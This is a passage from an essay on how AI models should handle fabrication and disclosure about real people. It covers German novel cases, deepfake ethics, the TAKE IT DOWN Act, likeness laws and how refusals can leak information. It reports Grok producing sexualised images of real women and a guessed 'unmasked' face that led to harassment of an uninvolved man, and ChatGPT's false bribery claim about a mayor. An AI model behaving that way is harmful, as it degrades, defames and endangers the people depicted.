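The Court set out a more precise test when it reviewed a ban on *Esra*, a 2003 novel by Maxim Biller. Its narrator, a writer, describes his failed relationship with an actress named Esra, including their sex life and her daughter's life-threatening illness. He largely blames her domineering mother, Lale, for the failure. Biller's former partner and her mother recognised themselves and sued. Biller had replaced the prizes they had won with invented ones, but many other details matched their lives.

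The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 13 June 2007* (2007) begins with whether people who know the plaintiff would recognise her in the character. She need not be famous, since being recognised by them may hurt her most. It is not enough that a careful scholar could trace the character back to her.

Judges must presume that a novel is fiction, so a person does not win a case merely by being recognisable in one. Nobody has a right not to inspire a character. The presumption does not cover a factual report falsely labelled a novel. Judges have to look at the text itself, because a standard disclaimer about coincidental similarities does not settle the matter either way.

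They then weigh how closely the character resembles the person against how intimate the material is. The injury is more serious when the resemblance is close, and the author has to fictionalise more as the material becomes more intimate. A user who wants a story about a disorganised teacher could therefore keep many of the real woman's traits. He would have to change more if the story is about her illness, and if it is about sex, he would have to change enough that readers would not connect the character with her.

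The Court, by five votes to three, reached different results for the two women. A lower court had described the mother's character, Lale, as a "depressed and mentally ill alcoholic", but much of Lale's story reached the reader as rumour and other people's recollections. The mother would have had to show that the book invited readers to take particular passages as fact, so the Court sent her case back. The daughter won, and the ban on the whole novel stood, because the narrator described her most intimate life as his own experience and readers could easily identify both her and her sick child.

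The Court did not require her to prove whether the sex scenes were true, because it thought she should not have to put up with readers wondering. For AI models, this reasoning makes the difference between disclosure and fabrication irrelevant when the material is intimate. Whether a true scene exposed her or a false one misrepresented her, strangers would be speculating about her sex life.

Two of the dissenting judges, Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt and Reinhard Gaier, replied that a reader who recognises a person still cannot know which scenes really happened. They feared that writers would have to avoid writing about sex altogether, since art draws on life, and doubted that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* would pass the test. The third dissenter, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, could not see why the presumption of fiction protected the account of the mother's drinking but not the passages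 about sex.

The dissenters are right that the test is bad at separating fact from fiction. It makes more sense as a way to protect intimate life from public speculation, whether or not the speculation is true. The majority also left room for art about painful real events. *Artistic Freedom versus Personality Rights* (Lamprecht-Weißenborn, 2008) reports that the Court soon afterwards found no violation in a play based on the killing of a 14-year-old girl, whose parent had complained.

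In all of these cases, some readers might have believed what they read. In 1987, the Court had reviewed depictions that nobody could believe, cartoons of the Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauß as a pig having sex with another pig dressed in a judge's robes. It upheld the cartoonist's conviction for insult because the drawings attacked Strauß's dignity as a human being. A year later, the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Hustler v. Falwell*. The two decisions show that Whitman's contrast can determine the result even when the facts are alike.

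### De Ruiter on control of one's image

A deepfake is a realistic recording, made with machine learning, in which a real person appears to do or say something she may never have done or said. The philosopher de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, tries to explain what is wrong with deepfakes apart from their consequences. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have wills of their own, so it is wrong to use someone merely as a means to one's own ends.
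2. A person's face and voice are central to her identity, both for herself and for those who know her.
3. A deepfake uses data from her face or voice to show her realistically in a scene that somebody else has chosen.
4. If she would object to the scene, its maker overrides her will about something central to who she is.

De Ruiter takes the principle about using people from Immanuel Kant. She adds the claim about identity because Kant identified people mainly with their minds, which makes it hard to explain why a false picture of someone's body should matter so much. She draws on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies and do not merely have them, and on surgeons and ethicists who have written about face transplants.

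She concludes that people have a right to "digital self-representation". Whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person depicted would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intends. A deepfake can be wrong without deceiving anyone, as a pornographic one would wrong the woman in it even if she were the only person who ever saw it. But a video in which the footballer David Beckham appears to speak nine languages for a malaria campaign is not wrong.

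Testimony from women who have found themselves in such videos supports part of this account. One of them, Tina, said it felt "weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be", an objection that doesn't depend on what others believed. But two others, Kate and Amy, stressed how believable the videos were, which fits a theory about deception at least as well.

The right may also be too broad. De Ruiter denies that people may fully determine how others represent them, but she also says that others may not make hyper-realistic footage of a person that the person would object to. This would rule out most good satire of a minister that uses such footage, because the minister would object to it. The right is too narrow in one respect, because it covers only realistic images and sound. The sexual story about the teacher in request 6 contains neither, although the premise about using people as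 means seems to apply to it too.

### Private deepfakes and private fantasies

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman he knows, using pictures she has posted online. The software guarantees that she will never find out and that he cannot show the video to anyone else. Most people would still think he has done something wrong. Yet few people condemn him for merely imagining the same scene. Philosophers call this puzzle the pervert's dilemma, and it consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

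1. It is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent.
3. If the deepfake stays completely secret, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

One proposed solution is that a single secret deepfake is no worse than a fantasy, but deepfake pornography is wrong as a social practice. Men make most of the videos, and most show women. Together the videos help reduce women to sexual objects, though no single video causes this. Sexual fantasies are common among both men and women, so they do not form the same kind of practice.

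This solution has awkward results. It leaves the individual maker with little responsibility and offers less to male victims. It also makes harm depend on how common a practice is. If a man draws realistic sexual pictures of women he has met and then destroys them, this would be harmless under the solution today, but possibly not in a society where many men did it.

Another response is to argue that a deepfake differs from a fantasy even when the deepfake is kept secret. The deepfake is an object made from the woman's own pictures, and it shows her in detail that its maker did not have to imagine. Stone reports in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that the philosopher Claire Benn takes a position of this kind, holding that anyone who uses a person's likeness in such material needs that person's permission. One can object that a vivid fantasy also draws on her likeness, as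 the man remembers it. Some philosophers therefore doubt that making a deepfake for purely private use is always wrong.

A company can decide what its model should do without solving the dilemma. It cannot guarantee that a picture will stay on one user's computer, so the condition of complete secrecy never holds in practice. It also sets a policy for everyone who makes the request, so even someone who accepts the social-practice solution should want the model to decline.

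### Rini and Cohen on domination and forced speech

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe two further harms that do not require deception. They call the first "virtual domination". Their argument starts from an old dispute among feminists about whether pornography treats women as objects. Those who defend some pornography point out that its performers can consent and help to design it. This defence does not apply to deepfake pornography, because neither the woman whose face appears nor the performer whose body appears has agreed to it. Reddit users casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular acts. Rini and Cohen infer from this demand for specific women that power over them was part of the appeal.

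That inference about motives is plausible but would be hard to prove for every user. A man may simply find one actress attractive. The argument about consent is stronger because it does not depend on what he feels.

Rini and Cohen call the other harm "illocutionary", after the philosophical term for what a person does by speaking. They illustrate it with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to accuse an opponent of having sex with pigs. He knows nobody will believe it but wants to make the man deny it. A deepfake could force a politician into the same position. Even if everyone believes him, he has had to make a humiliating denial. Rini and Cohen count this as a wrong against him as a speaker, separate from any distress or damage to his reputation.

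Accurate journalism also forces politicians to say things they would rather not say. The argument therefore works only if there is a separate reason to call the pressure illegitimate. In the pig case, one reason is that the claim is false. But Rini and Cohen also include a deepfake in which someone voices an opinion he really holds but had chosen to keep to himself. The fabrication forces him either to lie about the opinion or to admit to it.

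The harm to a private person may be having to deny a picture to people she knows rather than to the press. The teacher might have to explain to her headmaster, her pupils' parents and her own family that the body in the picture is not hers.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Sexual depictions are the hardest test for a theory that treats true and false material differently. Victims of authentic and of fake nude pictures describe much the same humiliation. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish either kind online without consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act nevertheless defines the two offences differently. This is how it treats pictures of adults:

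| | Authentic intimate image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| **What makes publication wrongful** | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy when the image was made or obtained | The person did not consent to publication |
| **Realism** | Not an issue | A reasonable person could not tell the image from an authentic one |
| **Harm** | Publication causes harm or the publisher intends harm | The same |
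| **Exceptions** | The person voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting, or it is a matter of public concern | The same |
| **Maximum prison term** | Two years | Two years |

The difference in the first row makes sense because a court can examine whether the woman expected privacy when somebody took a real photograph. She cannot have expected privacy in a forged scene, which never happened, so Congress made her consent the test for forgeries. American law bases its rule for authentic images on an idea from privacy law and its rule for forgeries on something closer to dignity, but the maximum sentence for publishing either is the same.

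Because the Act requires realism, it does not cover a cartoon or written story about the teacher, however degrading. It is less clear whether the Act covers a realistic picture of her with "fake" written across it. A defendant could argue that the label makes the picture distinguishable from an authentic one, and a prosecutor could answer that the image itself is still indistinguishable. The prosecutor has the better argument if the harm comes from her body being on display, as the streamer who objected to being seen "naked" suggested.

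The Act punishes publication and certain threats to publish, but not making a picture and keeping it. Since May 2026, it has also required covered platforms to remove an intimate image, real or forged, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to have xAI's assistant Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results as public replies. The woman in a photograph was not always an absent third party, because she could often see the request and the altered picture under her own post and object, although she could not stop it.

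The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes all sexualised images, not only those of real people who had not consented. Even if only a small share were of such people, the number of victims would be large.

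X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, California's attorney general opened one into xAI, and the European Commission began formal proceedings under the EU's law on large online platforms. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those responsible.

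The episode is strong evidence against relying on labels. Grok's pictures appeared under the originals, often beside the user's request, so many viewers must have known they were fake. Women still described the experience as a violation. The episode also shows how much a product's design matters. People could already make such pictures, but few tools had delivered them to the victim and her followers at once.

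### Likeness laws in Britain, Europe and the United States

In England and Wales it was already a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including one that only appears to show the person. A 2025 statute also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, and these offences took effect in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake and never shows it to anyone can therefore commit an offence, so British legislators have in effect treated a secret deepfake as different from a fantasy.

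A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to make sexually explicit deepfakes available to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive covers people who spread such pictures better than it covers companies that sell "nudification" tools for undressing people in photographs. After the Grok episode, members of the European Parliament called for an explicit ban on such tools in the EU's AI Act.

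Other proposals extend to depictions that are not sexual. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody.

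Both proposals treat a likeness partly as property that a person can license. That suits a singer whose voice someone has copied for a song, but it suits the teacher less well, since she doesn't want to sell her likeness and mainly wants people to leave it alone. A right that she can sign away could even weaken her position if an employer or an app includes the licence in its standard terms.

### The dead

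A dead person cannot object to a depiction or suffer from it, and in most American states nobody can sue for defaming the dead. In *Mephisto*, Germany's Constitutional Court took a middle position. It held that the right of personality ends at death, because only a living person can develop their personality, but that the state must still protect the dead from degradation. In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the commercially valuable parts of the right also outlast death, according to a list of cases in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*. The Danish and American proposals would likewise protect likenesses for a period after death.

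De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are usually best placed to judge what the dead person would have wanted. She also gives weight to explicit wishes, such as those of the actor Robin Williams, whose will barred commercial use of his image for 25 years. But relatives may also want money or want to hide embarrassing history. A model should not need the family's permission to write a scene about Napoleon. The case for restraint is strongest soon after a death, when a degrading depiction also hurts people who are grieving.

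### The free-expression objection

The main danger of a right to one's image is that powerful people will use it most. Politicians and celebrities can afford lawyers, and they have more unflattering depictions to suppress than the teacher does. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The video ended with an admission that it was fake, although Rini and Cohen note that some commenters apparently believed it. If Trump could have banned it merely because he objected, the party would have lost a way to make its argument.

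The objection is much weaker against a rule about realistic sexual images. A satirist can attack a minister's policies, vanity or hypocrisy without producing a convincing picture of her naked, and such pictures rarely add anything to the criticism. Written satire is harder to judge, because sexual jokes about powerful people have a long history, which includes the mock advertisement about Falwell. Public figures should have to tolerate more of this than private people, particularly when the joke concerns how they use their power.

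A company that declines a request also restricts speech less than a court that bans a book. Biller's publisher could not sell *Esra* anywhere in Germany, whereas a novelist can still write a scene himself after an assistant declines to write it. A company can therefore justify more caution than a court can, but only to a point, because if many people write with the same few assistants, a rule in one of them can affect a great deal of satire.

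### What dignity implies for models

A rule based on dignity should make the model more careful as a depiction becomes more recognisable, more realistic and more intimate. It should rule out sexual or naked depictions of an identifiable real person without that person's consent, even if the user promises to keep the result private or wants it labelled "fake".

Consent is hard to establish in a conversation. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* treats it as a key safeguard for digital copies of people but notes that how people can withdraw it also needs consideration. A user who says that the teacher agreed may be lying, or she may have agreed to something milder. Since the model cannot check with her, it should decline requests for sexual images of her even when the user claims to have permission. Developers who wanted to allow such images would need to let her give and withdraw consent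 herself.

The model can still write the comic spy story, because it is far from intimate. If the user wants to add her real illness or a sexual affair, the model should suggest using a character her colleagues would not recognise as her. It should also decline to present invented words as a real quotation from her, even if they are flattering.

The model can depict public figures much more freely in their public role, including in harsh and tasteless satire, but it should treat realistic sexual images of them as it would treat such images of the teacher. The rule is least certain in the middle of the scale, for example when a user wants a picture of his former boss crying or dressed as a clown. The boss might well object, but his objection alone cannot be enough reason to refuse, because people could then make very few jokes about each other. The model has to judge whether the picture makes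 fun of him or is meant to degrade him, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

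## Should the two harms have different rules?

Under privacy law, revealing a secret can wrong someone as much as spreading a falsehood. Defamation law covers only falsehoods, and a rule based on dignity would treat the two mostly alike. A company that trains one model has to choose between these approaches or combine them. Supporters of separate rules can argue that disclosure is permanent and can put people in physical danger, while invention has value. Supporters of a common rule can argue that victims suffer in both cases, that a model's knowledge is limited, and that a refusal can itself reveal information.

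### Corrections and permanent harm

One argument for separate rules runs as follows:

1. A correction can undo the harm of a falsehood.
2. Nothing can undo the harm of revealing a true secret.
3. Rules should be stricter where the harm is permanent.
4. Rules on disclosure should therefore be stricter than rules on fabrication.

The claim about secrets is nearly right. *InferPriv* (2026), a study of assistants that answer messages for a user, counts a privacy violation as soon as the recipient can infer a sensitive fact, since "the disclosure cannot be undone". *the emperor has no clothes* (2025), a blog post on British information law, describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses to release a patient's records but admits to having them. The admission already reveals something private, and a better-worded refusal afterwards cannot undo that. Some disclosures do become less harmful with time.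 The teacher cannot change her diagnosis, but she can change her telephone number and, with much more difficulty, her address.

The claim about corrections is weaker. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) had people read 27 statements about an invented man called John. One statement described something bad, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and some participants later read a retraction. In two of the three experiments, participants who read the retraction liked John about as much as people who had never read the accusation. In the other experiment, where John was accused of kicking his dog in the head, participants still thought somewhat worse of him after the retraction. The pooled results did not settle whether retracted accusations have a small lasting effect.

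Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a false claim may affect opinion for longer when it fits what people already believe about a group. In earlier research, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to lower people's opinion of a patient, and a retracted claim about tainted donations continued to hurt politicians from the party that participants opposed. So the teacher might recover more easily from an invented theft than from an invented mental illness.

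Video seems harder to correct. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which an official admits taking a bribe or a vegan influencer admits eating meat. Across three experiments, 129 participants were warned beforehand and accepted that the video was fake, but about half of them (64) still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. When the noise of a slot machine drowned out the official's incriminating words, only about one viewer in nine thought the video showed he was guilty. Because the official and the influencer were invented, some participants may have treated the deepfake as part of a story, as filmgoers do. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

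*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the teacher's, because the accused person did not appear in the video. The video showed a fake witness naming a local politician as the driver in a hit-and-run. In the first experiment, with 1,250 British participants, a warning made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

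Even these results overstate how well corrections work, because everyone who saw the claim also saw the warning or retraction within minutes. The stranger who reads that the teacher is a thief will probably never see a correction, because the teacher does not know what he read. The company may have a record of which account received the answer and could write to him, but someone would first have to notice the mistake.

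People can also deny true revelations. When Clark and Lewandowsky labelled an undoctored video of the official as a deepfake, the share of viewers who used it to find him guilty fell from 90% to 66%. The same label had little effect for the influencer, where the share fell from 83% to 79%. The teacher could also deny her real diagnosis and might persuade some people, but she would have to lie.

The argument therefore shows only a modest difference between the two harms, which is that a falsehood can be honestly remedied and the disclosure of a secret can't. This is a reason for companies to offer corrections. It is a poor reason to train a model to take falsehoods less seriously, because corrections rarely reach the people who need them.

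### The value of invention and the value of truth

Another argument compares what society would lose under each rule:

1. Satire, fiction and some biography need invention about real people.
2. Revealing a private person's address or illness seldom has comparable value.
3. Rules should leave more room for the more valuable activity.
4. Rules on fabrication should therefore be more lenient.

The first two claims are true, but the comparison is between the best fabrications and the worst disclosures. A forged report of the teacher's arrest has no more value than a disclosure of her address. Some disclosures are valuable. A nurse who wants help reporting that a surgeon operates drunk has to reveal something true, private and damaging about him. Journalists do the same when they expose misconduct.

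Courts have had to separate such cases from gossip. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), England's Court of Appeal considered a book about the singer Loreena McKennitt by a former friend, Niema Ash. It described McKennitt's health, her grief after her fiancé's death and a quarrel over a house. Ash argued that the book exposed hypocrisy, and the judges agreed that exposing hypocrisy can sometimes justify publication. They gave the example of the model Naomi Campbell, who could not keep her addiction secret because she had publicly denied taking drugs. But they found that McKennitt had not behaved badly or insincerely, and they upheld an order against publishing the private material.

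Biography supports the argument less than satire does. A biographer may imagine a conversation, but readers mostly want to know what happened, and that often includes things the subject would have preferred to hide. A rule that was lenient about invention and strict about private facts would favor biographers who make things up over those who report what happened.

Invented names can replace real ones in fiction about private people, but not in whistleblowing. A user who wants a story about a dishonest teacher loses very little by making up her name. A nurse reporting a surgeon has to give the surgeon's real name so the hospital knows whom to investigate. Satire about a minister needs the real minister, so the argument for using real people in fiction is strong for public figures and weak for everyone else.

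A strict response to falsehood can also suppress valuable truths. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. After he threatened to sue, OpenAI added a filter on his name, which blocked the false claim but also kept users from asking the chatbot about his whistleblowing.

### Physical danger

The argument from danger is the most intuitive of the three for separate rules:

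1. Someone who learns where a person is can go there and hurt her.
2. A false statement about her gives an attacker no such help.
3. Rules should be strictest where people could get hurt.
4. Rules on disclosure should therefore be stricter.

There is good evidence that disclosing even a single true fact to one person can be dangerous. *Oral disclosure of personal data* describes an English case about a woman who had left her job at a pub a few months earlier. Her abusive former partner tricked someone into giving him her contact details and used them to continue harassing her.

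But false accusations have led to violence too. In December 2016 a man fired a rifle inside a pizza restaurant in Washington after reading invented claims that it was the centre of a child-abuse ring. Nobody was hurt. In India in 2018, mobs killed about two dozen people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp.

The AI system Grok helped to produce a milder case in January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a picture. Experts told NPR (2026) that AI cannot reveal a masked face, so the face Grok supplied was a guess. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) explains that people online then named the agent as Steve Grove. Gizmodo's *Stop using AI to unmask the ICE agent who killed Renee Good* reported that a Steve Grove who owns a gun shop in Missouri, and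 has nothing to do with the immigration service, found his Facebook account full of messages. The users had asked for a disclosure about the agent, but Grok gave them a fabrication that harmed someone else.

An attacker needs a motive, which a false accusation can supply, and an opportunity, which an accurate address or timetable supplies. The two harms still differ, because only accurate information about the teacher's whereabouts leads an attacker to her. But a wrong address can endanger somebody else, so the risk of attack supports strict rules about both accusations and statements of where people live, whether or not those statements are correct.

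### Similar suffering

The case for a common rule often begins with the victim:

1. Rules should follow the harm to the absent third party.
2. A true claim and a false one can harm her equally.
3. The truth of a claim should therefore make no difference to the rule.

In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler describe some chatbot output as gossip, which involves a speaker, a listener and an absent person. They worry especially about gossip that passes from one chatbot to another, because no human is there to notice when a story goes too far. Their examples are mostly false or unfair claims, but true gossip can also cause the harms described in the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, which include shame and loss of reputation.

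English judges have adopted part of this argument. Many of Ash's claims about the quarrel over the house were false, and her lawyer argued that false claims could not be private information. Lord Justice Longmore replied that the question is whether information is private, "not whether it is true or false". The former judge Sir David Eady, quoted by the ALRC, Australia's law reform commission, gave a practical reason. If a woman had to go through an article about her sex life and mark which parts were accurate, the lawsuit would expose her further.

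This is convincing for sex and health, but less so for a theft conviction. If the teacher really stole money, she may suffer as much from the disclosure as an innocent woman would from a false accusation. But the innocent woman also suffers an injustice and, unlike the guilty one, wants people to know the truth. Readers have interests too. A school choosing a treasurer benefits from learning about a real theft, but loses a good candidate because of an invented one.

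Under Longmore's approach, the truth of a claim still affects whether there is a good enough reason to publish it, though not whether it is private. Ash said the public needed to hear the allegations about the house, so the trial judge had to decide whether they were true, because a false allegation cannot expose hypocrisy. Lord Justice Buxton also warned that courts might stop a claimant who complained mainly of falsehood and used privacy law to avoid the rules of defamation.

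### What the model can know

A shorter argument concerns what the model can do:

1. A model can follow separate rules only if it can tell which one applies.
2. When someone asks a factual question about a private person, it often cannot tell whether its answer would be true.
3. Separate rules are therefore unworkable for such questions.

The evidence supports the claim about whether models can distinguish recall from invention, but the argument does not apply when a user asks for invented content, because the request already establishes that the content is untrue.

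Defenders of separate rules could also have the model check only whether a reliable page supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true. This solves most of the problem for public figures. For private people, there may be no page to check, and searching for one may turn up facts that the user should not have.

### Refusal as evidence

The remaining argument concerns what people learn when a model declines to answer:

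1. If a model refuses more often when a damaging fact is true, a refusal is evidence that the fact is true.
2. A rule against disclosure should not itself disclose the fact.
3. The decision to refuse should therefore not depend on whether the fact is true.

Separate rules would lead to refusals that reveal what they are meant to withhold. Suppose a company trains its model to withhold true convictions and to reject false accusations. When a parent asks whether a teacher has a conviction, the model answers "no" if she has none and "I can't discuss that" if she has one. Any parent who asks the same question about a few of her colleagues will soon work out what the second answer means.

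Real models are less consistent, so Bayes' rule is needed to calculate how much a refusal reveals. The rule shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose 5% of the people a user might ask about have a conviction. The model refuses in 90% of the cases where there is a conviction and, out of general caution, in 20% of the cases where there is none. Then:

P(conviction | refusal) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%

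Among 1,000 people, 50 have a conviction, and the model refuses to discuss 45 of them. It also refuses to discuss 190 of the 950 who have none. So 45 of the 235 refusals, or about 19%, concern people with a conviction. A refusal raises the user's estimate of the chance that the teacher has a conviction from 5% to about 19%, though the model has stated nothing about her. She probably does not have one, but a cautious landlord might still turn her down.

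The result depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates, here 4.5 to 1. If the model refused equally often in both cases, the probability would stay at 5%. Reducing unnecessary refusals is normally an improvement, but here it makes the remaining refusals more revealing. If the company cut the unnecessary refusal rate from 20% to 2% and changed nothing else, the probability after a refusal would rise to about 70%.

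Asking again can make matters worse. If the refusals were independent, two in a row would raise the probability to about 52%. One model's refusals about one person are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, though a user could get closer to 52% by asking several different assistants.

Governments have long dealt with this problem. Britain's freedom of information law usually requires public bodies to say whether they hold requested information, but it lets them "neither confirm nor deny" this when either answer would reveal too much. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the ICO, the country's information regulator, describes a request to the education department for complaints against Dominic Cummings, a political adviser. Either answer would have revealed whether anyone had complained about him, so the regulator accepted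 that the department could refuse to say.

Refusing to confirm or deny that information is held works only if officials also do it when they don't hold the information. A tribunal noted that otherwise the reply would amount to an admission. The regulator therefore advises public bodies to treat all requests of the same type alike. In another of its cases, London's authorities declined to say whether the mayor had an official car, because either answer could help an attacker plan. The regulator does not recommend the reply for every request. Confirming or denying that there are complaints about banks in general reveals little about any one bank, but doing so for a single branch may reveal a good deal.

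Computer scientists found the same problem in databases that answer statistical questions but refuse when an answer would expose an individual. Suppose a database reveals that three salaries add up to 15, then refuses to give the highest. If it refuses only when the answer would reveal somebody's salary, each salary must be 5, because any higher maximum would leave it unclear who earned what. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) proposed "simulatable auditing", in which the program decides whether to refuse using only the questions and its earlier answers. The person asking already knows these, so he could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that such programs provably leak nothing about the actual data.

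An assistant could follow a similar principle by deciding from the question alone whether to discuss a private person's convictions. It should decide before searching, because a refusal after a search may depend on what the search found. Refusal rates can still differ between kinds of fact. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants with memory, found refusals in 31.3% of tests about identifiers and 4.8% of tests about preferences. Such a difference reveals nothing about a particular person, because the user already knows what kind of fact he requested.

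A refusal can also leak the information it is meant to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had access to protected information and received adversarial requests for it. They leaked it in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted the protected value while refusing to provide it.

A refusal can arouse suspicion even when it has nothing to do with a true secret. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and David Mayer. Willison pointed out that many of the people with these names had complained about false claims. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* found five discussions about Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other users guessed he had asked OpenAI to remove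 his data under European privacy law. Readers don't know how often a model actually refuses, so they make up their own explanations. A model can make suspicion less likely by giving its reason, for example that it does not discuss any private person's criminal record.

If the teacher has no conviction, a rule of uniform refusal denies her the help that a plain "no" would give, though it leaves her no worse off than before the parent asked. When the accusation is already public and a reliable source has disproved it, the model should point to that source, since the user could have found the correction himself.

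Under this argument, refusals can't depend on whether a claim is true, but questions and stories can have different rules. A model can write the comic spy story and decline to discuss convictions without revealing anything. It would reveal something only if it wrote stories inventing affairs for most people but refused when the person had really had one.

### Sorting requests by other properties

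If truth is an awkward basis for a rule, other properties may work better. Each pair of requests below changes one such property and keeps the truth of the content the same.

| What changes | Truth in both versions | Less harmful version | More harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether it is presented as fact** | False | A comic sketch about the teacher's arrest | A realistic news report of the same arrest |
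| **Whether it is intimate** | True | A message that she is away until March | A message that she is having cancer treatment until March |
| **Whether she is a private person** | True | A minister's old conviction for theft | The teacher's old conviction for theft |
| **Whether it is likely to circulate** | True | A summary of her letter for the sister who cares for her | The same summary for a parents' group chat |
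| **Whether she consented** | False | A realistic video of her singing, which she approved for a party | The same video, made without asking her |

In every row, most people would want the model to be more careful with the version on the right. Truth is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. A model can usually detect from the conversation whether a request is intimate and whether the user wants a news report or a joke. It has less evidence about circulation and can seldom verify consent.

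The opposite test is to change only whether the content is true. This makes little difference to a realistic sexual picture or a stranger's request for the teacher's address, but it matters a great deal when a voter asks about a minister's conviction. Truth also matters in harmless answers, such as which subject the teacher teaches according to the school's website.

Truth can make an output worse, as when a comic story includes the teacher's real affair. A single rule that favoured true statements would wrongly count that truth in the story's favour.

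None of the other properties can completely replace truth either. The teacher might consent to a reference letter that credits her with a degree she does not have, but the letter would still be unacceptable because it deceives the employer. Truth is therefore still important in statements presented as fact, especially about public figures, but it matters little when the material is intimate or reveals where somebody lives.

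### Separate rules, consent or weighing

These arguments leave three main positions, although few people hold any of them in a pure form.

Under **separate rules**, a model would treat disclosure as a question of who should have the information and fabrication as a question of what the audience would believe. Minnesota's Supreme Court came close to this when it accepted privacy claims over true revelations and left false ones to defamation law. Ángel and Calo worry that a broad idea of privacy hides the value at stake, which also favors separate rules. The best argument for them comes from political speech, where a model could report a minister's real conviction, decline to invent one and still write satire about her. Separate rules also fit the remedies, since victims of fabrication want a correction and victims of disclosure want silence. They work less well for private people, because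 the model often doesn't know whether a claim about them is true and so can't tell which rule applies. If it tries to find out, its refusals can reveal the answer.

Under **one consent rule**, the model's decision would depend only on whether the person agreed to the disclosure or depiction. De Ruiter comes close to this view for realistic deepfakes, and Benn for sexual uses of a likeness. In *McKennitt v Ash*, Buxton said similarly that it was for McKennitt to decide how much of her private information to publish. The rule works best for a fake naked picture, because the model can apply it without any information about the woman's body or past. It also prevents refusals from revealing secrets, since the decision does not depend on them.

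But a consent rule applied to everything would make assistants almost useless for ordinary life. A tenant could not get help with a complaint about her landlord, and a politician could block any joke about himself. The model also could not get consent from everyone it comes across. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes mailboxes full of other people's messages, note-taking programs that record whole meetings, and wearable devices that pick up the speech of passers-by.

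Under **case-by-case weighing**, the model would compare the harm to the absent third party with the value of the output. The Court of Appeal does this when it balances private life against free expression, as does Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in its decisions on novels. Nissenbaum takes a similar approach when she asks whether a flow of information serves the purposes of its setting. Of the three positions, only weighing deals well with the case of the nurse and the drunken surgeon, where the information is true, private, damaging and important to pass on.

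Balancing the interests in each case is unpredictable. In *A v B* (2002), a case about a footballer's affairs, the Court of Appeal thought the public could have a legitimate interest in even trivial facts about famous people. Two years later, in *Von Hannover*, the European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view in ruling on photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco's private life. In *McKennitt v Ash*, the Court of Appeal followed the European court. If courts with full evidence and months to think can differ this much, a model that hears only the user's side will often be inconsistent. A persistent user can also reword his request until the model agrees to it.

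Weighing is the best of the three for most requests, as long as fixed rules settle the cases where weighing would add little. A model does not need to weigh anything before refusing to make a sexual picture of someone without her consent or to tell a stranger where she lives. For other requests, it should rely as far as possible on what it can tell from the request, such as the purpose and intended audience. It should consider whether a claim is true only after deciding that the user could properly have the answer.

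## What AI companies' published rules say

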